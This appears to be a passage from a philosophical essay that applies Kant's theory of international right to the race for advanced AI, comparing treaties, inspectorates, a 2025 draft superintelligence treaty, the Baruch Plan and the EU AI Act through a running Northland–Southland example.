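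This is a good answer to the claim that a race is inevitable, if the payoffs are roughly right, but it deals only with whether Southland will keep its word. Suppose Northland is certain that it will, so *p* is 1, and Southland is equally certain of Northland. They sign a treaty that forbids either to train an AI with more than a fixed amount of computing power. A year later, Northland's engineers find a method that gives the same results with a tenth of the computing power. They use it to build a system far more capable than anyone expected the treaty to allow, while staying under the limit. Northland's ministers say they have complied because the treaty restricts computing power, but Southland's ministers say its purpose was to restrict what the machines could do.

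Inspectors can't settle this dispute, because both sides agree about what is in the data centre. It is the same kind of dispute as the kingdoms had over the river that moved. If Southland concludes that Northland is racing, it will start a larger project of its own, and Northland will call that the first breach, though neither has lied or cheated. The table assumes that both know which actions count as restraint, but without a common judge, neither has to accept the other's opinion on that.

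Such disputes are likely. Katzke and Futerman admit that better algorithms, or methods for training one system at many sites, could make superintelligence harder to control. They expect that a project to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, and they borrow Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's theory that arms control works best for technologies that can be distinguished in this way. Vaynman and Volpe are less hopeful. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so closely connected and often work in the same way. If a sincere dispute about a breach had a one in ten chance of arising each year, and any such dispute ended the treaty, the treaty would have about a one in three chance of collapsing within four years.

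Two kingdoms that prefer restraint would probably try to amend the treaty first, and they might succeed. But without a judge, the kingdom with the better laboratories would have more influence over what the treaty means.

### Existing law, competition and private firms

States today are only partly in a state of nature, since they have the UN Charter, a world court and several centuries of custom. Kant's contemporaries had nothing like the Charter's ban on force. But there are hardly any agreed rules about how far each rival in an AI race may go, which is what they would most likely fight over. Ripstein reads Kant as saying that states need a court that can settle their disputes, and the main competitors don't accept one. Kleingeld reads him as saying that they would eventually need someone to enforce the court's rulings as well. On either reading, the race takes place in a partly lawless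 condition, and states can start from existing law in trying to leave it.

Another objection is that competition wrongs nobody. A foreign firm that sells a better chatbot leaves you as free as you were, just as a rival who outbids you for a house does. Kant's principles give no one a right to be protected from losing, and much of what newspapers call the AI race is competition of this kind. But the objection doesn't cover competitors who expose outsiders to the risk of disaster or try to gain the power to dictate to them. Kant says little about whether exposing someone to a risk wrongs him, but the duty to leave the state of nature doesn't depend on that, because in §54 he condemns staying in the lawless condition itself.

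Experts disagree about whether racing makes disaster more likely. Miles Brundage thinks rivalry already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety and security. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty about what rivals can do, and that a faster, more open race might be more stable. If she is right, the case for slowing down is weaker, but the case for a common judge is as strong as before, because one government may believe Brundage and another Kreps, and at present each acts on its own opinion. The objection about competition does limit how much shared law the duty requires. States need it for AI that endangers people abroad or could subjugate them, and can leave the rest to the market and their own parliaments.

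Firms do most of the racing, but Kant's argument about states still applies when they race across borders. Two American firms are not in a state of nature with each other, because they have common courts and a legislature that can regulate them both. If the regulations are poor, that is a reason to improve them. There is no shared legislature when an American firm's agent enters an Australian server, or when an American and a Chinese firm each cut back on safety tests for fear of the other. No firm or single government can make a law that binds the firm's foreign competitors. Kant included relations between individuals of different states in the law of nations (§53), so his account can cover these cases. A government that lets its firms take risks with the lives of foreigners has also made a decision on behalf of people who can't vote it out. The duty to establish a common law therefore falls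 on states.

### Should the best-governed state win?

Some people accept that the race is dangerous and conclude that a democracy should win it. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that superintelligence would give its owners complete dominance over everyone else. That year Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority." Katzke and Futerman quote both and argue that such a race would defeat its own purpose. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They argue that three dangers follow from these assumptions.

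One danger is war, because a rival that expects an American project to put it at America's mercy has a strong reason to attack before the project succeeds. The rival might hold back if it didn't understand what was at stake, but then the United States would have no race to win. It might also hold back if it were deceived about how far the project had got, but data centres of this size, with their power supplies and hundreds of researchers, are hard to hide. Or it might hold back because it expected to win the race itself, but then the race would be close, and the lead that was supposed to leave time for safety work would disappear.

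The race would also make it harder to keep control of the AI. To overpower every other army and every other AI, a system would have to improve suddenly, because a gradual lead would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. A sudden improvement would leave engineers the least time to check whether their methods of control still worked. Even if the methods worked, the few people in charge of the system would gain much the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. They would have built it quickly and in secret, without the public oversight that makes a democracy worth defending.

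If AI improves military power gradually, as electricity did, all three dangers are smaller, but a state that comes second also loses less, so states have less reason to race. Katzke and Futerman's argument therefore works well against people who want to race because they expect a decisive advantage, but less well against a government that wants a modest lead.

Kant's objection to a winner is different, because it would apply even if the race ended well. Suppose Northland is an excellent republic, wins without a war and treats Southland generously. Southland's citizens would then be safe only for as long as Northland's voters wished them to be. Northland would be their master, and Kant counts having even a kind master as a loss of freedom.

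The case for a democratic lead still has some merit. If Southland is a despotism that refuses every offer of a common law, Northland would be foolish to stop its own work. Kant doesn't ask it to (6:307), and in the example above, a state that restrains itself alone gets nothing. Northland may therefore keep pace to defend itself, but this doesn't entitle it to aim for dominance or to refuse talks if Southland later agrees to them.

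### What states may do in the meantime

Hendrycks and colleagues think that rivals already restrain one another through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which they model on nuclear deterrence. A state that seeks a monopoly on superintelligence must expect others to sabotage its project, so it will hold back. Rivals could escalate from spying to secretly tampering with the system or its training data, and then to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes are among the last options, and Hendrycks and colleagues think they would probably be unnecessary. They say that states could make this existing situation safer by telling one another which projects would provoke which response, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals inspect them.

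In Kant's terms, this is a balance of power. It might postpone a disaster, which is worthwhile. But on their account, a state can expect to lose its project if "any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk," so each state judges for itself whether another's project is too dangerous. They count it as an advantage that deterrence works without long treaty negotiations, but Kant would see that as a reason to regard the arrangement as a truce.

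A standoff based on threats of sabotage may not be very stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) accepts that such a standoff may be the default outcome, but adds that it is stable only if each side can see what the others are doing and stop it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers what would happen if data centres became so secure that hackers and infiltrators could no longer disrupt them. The only remaining threat would be to bomb them, and a state that doubted its rivals would do so might take the risk.

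Kant would also rank the methods differently. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer secret sabotage to open attack because it is less likely to lead to a wider war. But bribing or blackmailing a rival's engineers comes close to the incitement to treason that Kant forbids at 8:346, and he also rules out spies, to preserve the trust that any later agreement needs. His rule is hard to accept in full, because corrupting a training run kills nobody, while a missile may kill hundreds. But his worry about trust is sound. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that sabotage is easy to conceal because training runs often go wrong in unpredictable ways. For the same reason, a government whose project fails for ordinary reasons may blame its rival, and each such suspicion lowers *p*.

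Kant's idea of an unjust enemy gives deterrence its best support. A government that announced that it intended to dominate all others permanently would fit his definition, and disabling its data centres might be the mildest way for the others to stop it. But few governments will announce such an intention, and a project to cure diseases may look much like a project to win wars from the outside, so the attackers would usually be guessing at the government's intentions.

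Until there is a common law, a state may build defences, protect its systems from theft and keep up with rivals who refuse to stop. It can make its own restraint conditional on theirs and let them verify that it is complying. It should also warn other states promptly when its firms' agents have entered their computers, which takes little effort and would have saved Australia several weeks. It may not put off talks until it has won the race, because it would then be offering the others a constitution on a conqueror's terms.

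## What institution would end the lawless condition in AI?

Suppose Northland and Southland sign a treaty that limits any training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, to 10²⁴ operations. Northland then trains a model with 8 × 10²³ operations, on exercises that a second AI system wrote. Writing the exercises took another 4 × 10²³ operations. Southland adds the two figures, gets 1.2 × 10²⁴ and says that Northland broke the treaty. Northland replies that writing the exercises was not part of the training run, so the run stayed a fifth below the limit.

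Several kinds of institution could deal with this dispute. The weakest is a standing congress, where governments talk. An inspectorate could check the facts and report breaches, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, drafted a treaty that its members would also enforce against outsiders. States could also cede binding authority over AI alone, as the United States proposed for atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946 and as the European Union's members have partly done for AI models.

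| | Who makes the rule | Who judges a breach | Who enforces | Who may leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | The members, by agreement | Each member for itself | Each member for itself | Any member, at any time |
| Atomic Energy Agency | The parties to a treaty | A board of governments | The Security Council, unless a member vetoes it | Any party, on three months' notice |
| Draft treaty of 2025 | The United States and China, once it is in force | The United States and China, if they agree | Any party, by force if necessary | Any party, but the ban still applies to it |
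| Baruch Plan | An international authority, under a treaty | The authority and the Security Council, with no veto | The Security Council | Baruch proposed no right to leave |
| European Union | Member governments and an elected parliament | The Commission, then the Court of Justice | The Commission, by fining companies | A member state, by leaving the Union |

### A standing congress

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientific experts, who report every year on AI's capabilities and risks but may not tell governments what to do. It also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and other groups, and scheduled its first session for July 2026 in Geneva. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

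China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). After Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, they announced another round for November and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, as Xinhua reported in *Urgent* (2026).

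ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments, which describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits but give it different names. President Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that the two leaders had agreed on his term, but the Chinese statement calls the talks the "AI Dialogue". The name matters little, but the governments were already giving different accounts of what they had agreed.

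Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is vaguer, reporting that Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The next round of the US-China AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

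Bessent's version is a sensible rule of conduct. But if an officer takes one minute to approve four hundred targets that a machine has chosen, each government will decide for itself whether a human was involved.

The dispute over Northland's training run would fare no better. Southland could raise it at the next session, or use the incident channel that night. Northland's ministers might produce their records, and the UN's scientists might report that most engineers count the writing of exercises as part of training. That could satisfy a government that wants an excuse to back down. If it doesn't, the talks end with the two kingdoms still in disagreement.

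Capps and Rivers, who think Kant's final goal was a loose confederation, should approve of this kind of institution, and Kleingeld could accept it as a first stage. But these talks fall short even of the congress in §61, where ministers would submit their complaints to arbitration. Byrd and Hruschka would say that the two kingdoms are still in a condition of war.

Governments could bring the talks up to Kant's standard by appointing arbitrators in advance. Delay would still do more harm than it did at The Hague in Kant's century. A mediator who arrives three weeks into a border war can shorten it. But if Northland's model is as dangerous as Southland fears, a ruling three weeks after the training run ends may be too late, because Northland will already have the model and can copy it.

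### What governments and laboratories said in late 2026

The American government opposed anything stronger than talks. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he thought the technology's bad elements needed careful management, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Bessent expected the talks to cover how to test advanced models before release. He also told an interviewer that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

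Xi spoke more warmly of cooperation. The Daily Jagran quotes him as saying in July that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and he has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. Such a community might help poorer countries a lot, but it wouldn't limit what China may train or let anyone else judge whether China had kept to a limit.

Some AI companies were more willing to slow down than the US government was. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of September 2026, Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed about the pace and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry didn't need to slow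 down. Evaluators could give governments better evidence about a training run. But no company can give two governments a common judge, so Amodei can't bring about global cooperation, the part of his proposal that bears on Kant's duty, by himself.

Kant describes much the same unwillingness at 8:357, and he didn't think that it released states from their duty.

### Inspectors without an army

The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, sends inspectors to check that states aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons must accept these checks. Based on the inspectors' findings, the agency's board of 35 governments can declare a state in breach and report it to the Security Council, which may impose sanctions or authorise force. A state may leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary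 events have endangered its supreme interests.

North Korea tested every part of this arrangement. In 1992, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) analysed samples from its nuclear plant and concluded that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused them access to two suspicious sites and in March 1993 gave notice that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended its withdrawal a day before the notice ran out, then left in January 2003, claiming that it owed only one more day's notice. The IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council both times, but the Council did little until North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006. The Council then imposed sanctions, even though the country had left the treaty, but North Korea kept its bombs.

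The inspectors had been right, so the weakness was in enforcement. In Iran's case, the board found on 12 June 2025 that the country was in breach of its obligations. The next day Israel, which has never signed the treaty, began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joined in nine days later. The agency had no control over either state's attacks, and the board's vote hadn't authorised them.

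In the dispute over the training run, inspectors would read the records of Northland's data centre, and a board would vote on whether the two figures belong together. Neither kingdom would make the ruling, so Ripstein's reading gives this model some support. But a board of governments is a poor court, since its members can vote with their allies. Ripstein would have reason to prefer independent judges. Varden would want more than judges, because neither kingdom would have assurance that the other would obey.

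The agency's record is also a doubtful guide to AI, because the treaty exempts the five states it recognises as nuclear powers from required inspections. The United States and China, the states that most need inspecting for AI, are both among those five, and either could veto the Security Council's response to a finding against it.

Independent judges would not remove the veto, and the great powers show little enthusiasm for them. According to *البيت الأبيض*, a report in the Saudi newspaper Okaz, the United States, Russia and China issued a joint statement in November 2026 that criticised the International Criminal Court and insisted on state officials' immunity from it. That court tries individuals, not states, so the statement only indicates the three powers' general attitude.

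### How much of a judge's work can inspectors do?

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear bombs larger than 150 kilotons underground. Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent for a numerical limit on AI training, because a number leaves less room for argument than a description. Even so, in the 1980s American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, based on the strength of the shock waves. Many seismologists objected that the rock under the Soviet test site carried shocks better than the rock in Nevada, which made Soviet explosions look larger than they were. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's site, and in 1990 they ratified the treaty. Better measurement settled most of the dispute because it was about a fact.

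Measurement helped less with a huge radar that American satellites found near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in 1983. Under a 1972 treaty, each side could build missile-warning radars only at the edge of its territory, facing outwards, and this one was far inland. The Soviet government said it was for tracking satellites, which the treaty allowed. Both governments knew where the radar was and which way it faced, but they disagreed about what kind of radar it was. No court could rule on it, and the dispute lasted until 1989, when the Soviet foreign minister admitted that the radar broke the treaty.

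Northland's training run could raise both kinds of question. If Northland had hidden the computation that went into the exercises, inspectors could settle much of the dispute by finding it. But once both kingdoms accept the figures, they only have to decide whether to add them together, which can't be settled by measurement.

A careful drafter can answer the question in advance. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act counts the computation used to generate artificial training data towards a model's total, so Southland is right by that rule. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, its internal numerical settings. This definition covers a system that improves by practising against itself, but it is less clear whether it covers one that writes exercises for another system. An extra sentence could fix this, but even a more precise rule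 would eventually need a judge, as with Anna and Ben's boundary.

Inspectors can therefore leave a judge with fewer and easier cases. They may also prevent the most dangerous disputes, in which a government attacks because it has guessed wrongly about what its rival is building. But they can't replace the judge, even if they are perfectly honest and their instruments never fail.

### A treaty that outsiders can't escape

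Scher and colleagues want to stop everyone from building superintelligence until it is safe, which they think may take decades. Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, although some existing models used more. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times as many. The draft would also restrict research, because better methods have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year.

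An Executive Council, consisting at first of the United States and China, would administer the agreement. Suppose Northland and Southland held those two seats. Any training run above 10²² operations would need advance written approval from both kingdoms' inspectors, so Northland would have to show its code and data before it started, and Southland's inspector could refuse. This is an advantage over a congress, because the dispute would arise before the model existed. But Southland would win just by objecting, even if its interpretation of the treaty was worse. Northland could block Southland's next run in the same way.

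If Northland went ahead in secret, the Council could order an inspection within 24 hours, require Northland to give up hardware, or recommend force. But the Council decides by consensus, and the draft makes no exception for a member accused of the breach, so Northland could block both the inspection and the verdict. Southland might then act alone, because Article XII lets any party with "credible evidence" of a forbidden project take "Protective Actions", including sabotage and military strikes, as a last resort. The Council would review the strike afterwards, again by consensus, so in a dispute between the two leading members, each would still judge its own case.

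For everyone else, it would be much more like a government. If Brazil stays out and trains a model above the limit, any party may disable its data centres, and the other parties promise not to treat this as aggression. If Brazil joins, it may recommend amendments, but only the Council can adopt them. To leave, it must give 12 months' notice and, within that time, hand over its large clusters of chips or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it still faces Protective Actions if it breaks the limit.

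Byrd and Hruschka's reading comes closest to supporting this model, since they allow force against states that refuse a common law. The draft also contains something like their presumption of badness, because unauthorised training above the limit counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its purpose. But they want a republican constitution, in which a state that is compelled to join has a share in making the law. Under the draft, Brazil would have no such share, and two foreign governments could lower its training limit without its vote. The draft is closer to Carson's proposal that the great powers unite and compel the rest, and Kleingeld's argument from political autonomy counts against both.

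Scher and colleagues could answer that nobody is forcing Brazil to become a member. They could say that the other states are stopping it from doing something that might kill everyone, and that people may defend themselves without a common law. If training runs of this size carried such a risk, it would be hard to find a reading of Kant that required states to do nothing. But this answer justifies defence against Brazil, not a right to make law for it. Giving other states votes, and barring an accused member from voting on its own case, would make the agreement much more lawful, but it would also make the United States and China less willing to sign.

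They don't expect anyone to sign soon, and they sketch a gradual route like Kleingeld's path from a league to a federation. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, open secure channels between officials, and notify each other of large training runs. Binding limits would come later. The incident channel and the Shenzhen agreement on military decisions roughly match the early steps.

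### Ceding authority over one subject

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that the United Nations create an authority to own or manage every dangerous atomic activity in the world, starting with the uranium mines. Any state that broke the rules would be punished, and no great power could veto its own punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

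The American advisers whose report Baruch built on saw that international ownership would make breaches easier to recognise. If no state may run a uranium mine, an inspector who finds a state running one doesn't have to ask what the mine is for. An AI authority that owned all the largest data centres would simplify the dispute over the training run in the same way. Northland would be in breach as soon as it had a data centre capable of such a run, no matter how it counted the exercises.

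An authority like this, if states joined it freely, would be Kleingeld's state of states, limited to a single subject, but getting states to join is difficult. Under the American plan of 1946, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop its own project while the United States still had its bombs and a friendly majority in the United Nations. The Soviets proposed instead that the Americans destroy their bombs first. In December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. States negotiating an AI authority would also have to agree on who must give up what first.

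Even if every state agreed to a world authority over AI, the officials in charge of the world's most capable AI could acquire the kind of power Kant feared in a universal monarchy. They might also extend the authority's powers to other matters, since nearly everything uses computers.

The European Union has binding law on AI without any such owner. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from companies that supply general-purpose AI models in the Union, test the models, order a company to withdraw one, and fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or 15 million euros if that is more. Companies can challenge these decisions in the Union's courts, whose rulings bind the Commission and the member governments. The Union has no army and relies on national courts and officials to enforce its law.

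If a company, rather than a kingdom, had carried out a run ten times as large as Northland's, it would have crossed the Act's line of 10²⁵ operations if the exercises counted. Crossing that line brings extra safety duties, not a ban. The company could argue its case, the Commission would decide, and the judges could overrule the Commission. Both sides would have a common judge, which neither the congress nor the draft treaty provides.

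But the Commission has no power over a model that a member state trains solely for its army, because the Act exempts defence and national security. None of the 27 members leads the AI race either, so they gave up much less than the United States or China would. Varden could count this arrangement as one of the voluntary regional steps she recommends. It is not quite Kleingeld's final goal, because members can leave the Union, as Britain did in 2020.

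### Is one subject enough?

Kant tells states to leave the state of nature, and he never suggests that they may leave it for one subject and stay in it for the rest. Suppose Northland and Southland had a perfect authority for AI, with lawmakers, judges and the means of enforcement, but shared no other law. Armies would still decide who owned the village. Northland could also get around the AI authority by threatening to occupy the village unless Southland dropped its complaint about the training run.

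The scope of an AI authority would also be hard to define. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the United States tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that analysts expected Beijing to answer further restrictions in kind. One government could call such a rule a safety measure, and another a trade barrier or a step in an arms race. The authority would need a judge to decide whether the dispute fell within its powers, and each state would want that judge to leave its own measures alone.

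Even if the duty requires states to have shared law only where they affect one another, that does little to justify limiting an authority over the United States and China to AI. The two countries also affect one another through trade, at sea and with their nuclear weapons.

A better defence is that states can carry out the duty in parts. In §61 Kant asks them to keep approaching perpetual peace, even if they can never reach it. In 1952 France, West Germany and four other countries put their coal and steel under a common authority and court, partly to make another war between France and Germany impossible, since both needed coal and steel to arm. Each country kept its own army, and there were many other disputes the court could not decide. But for coal and steel they now had common rules and judges whom no single government controlled, so in that area they had left the state of nature.

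An authority for AI could do the same if it had a judge of this kind. The step is easier on Ripstein's reading than on Kleingeld's, because states can extend a court's jurisdiction one subject at a time, whereas a federation also needs lawmakers and a force. On either reading, states would still be bound by the rest of the duty. Similarly, if Ben offered Anna a court for quarrels about goats but not about the boundary, she should accept it, but she would still be entitled to a judge for the boundary.
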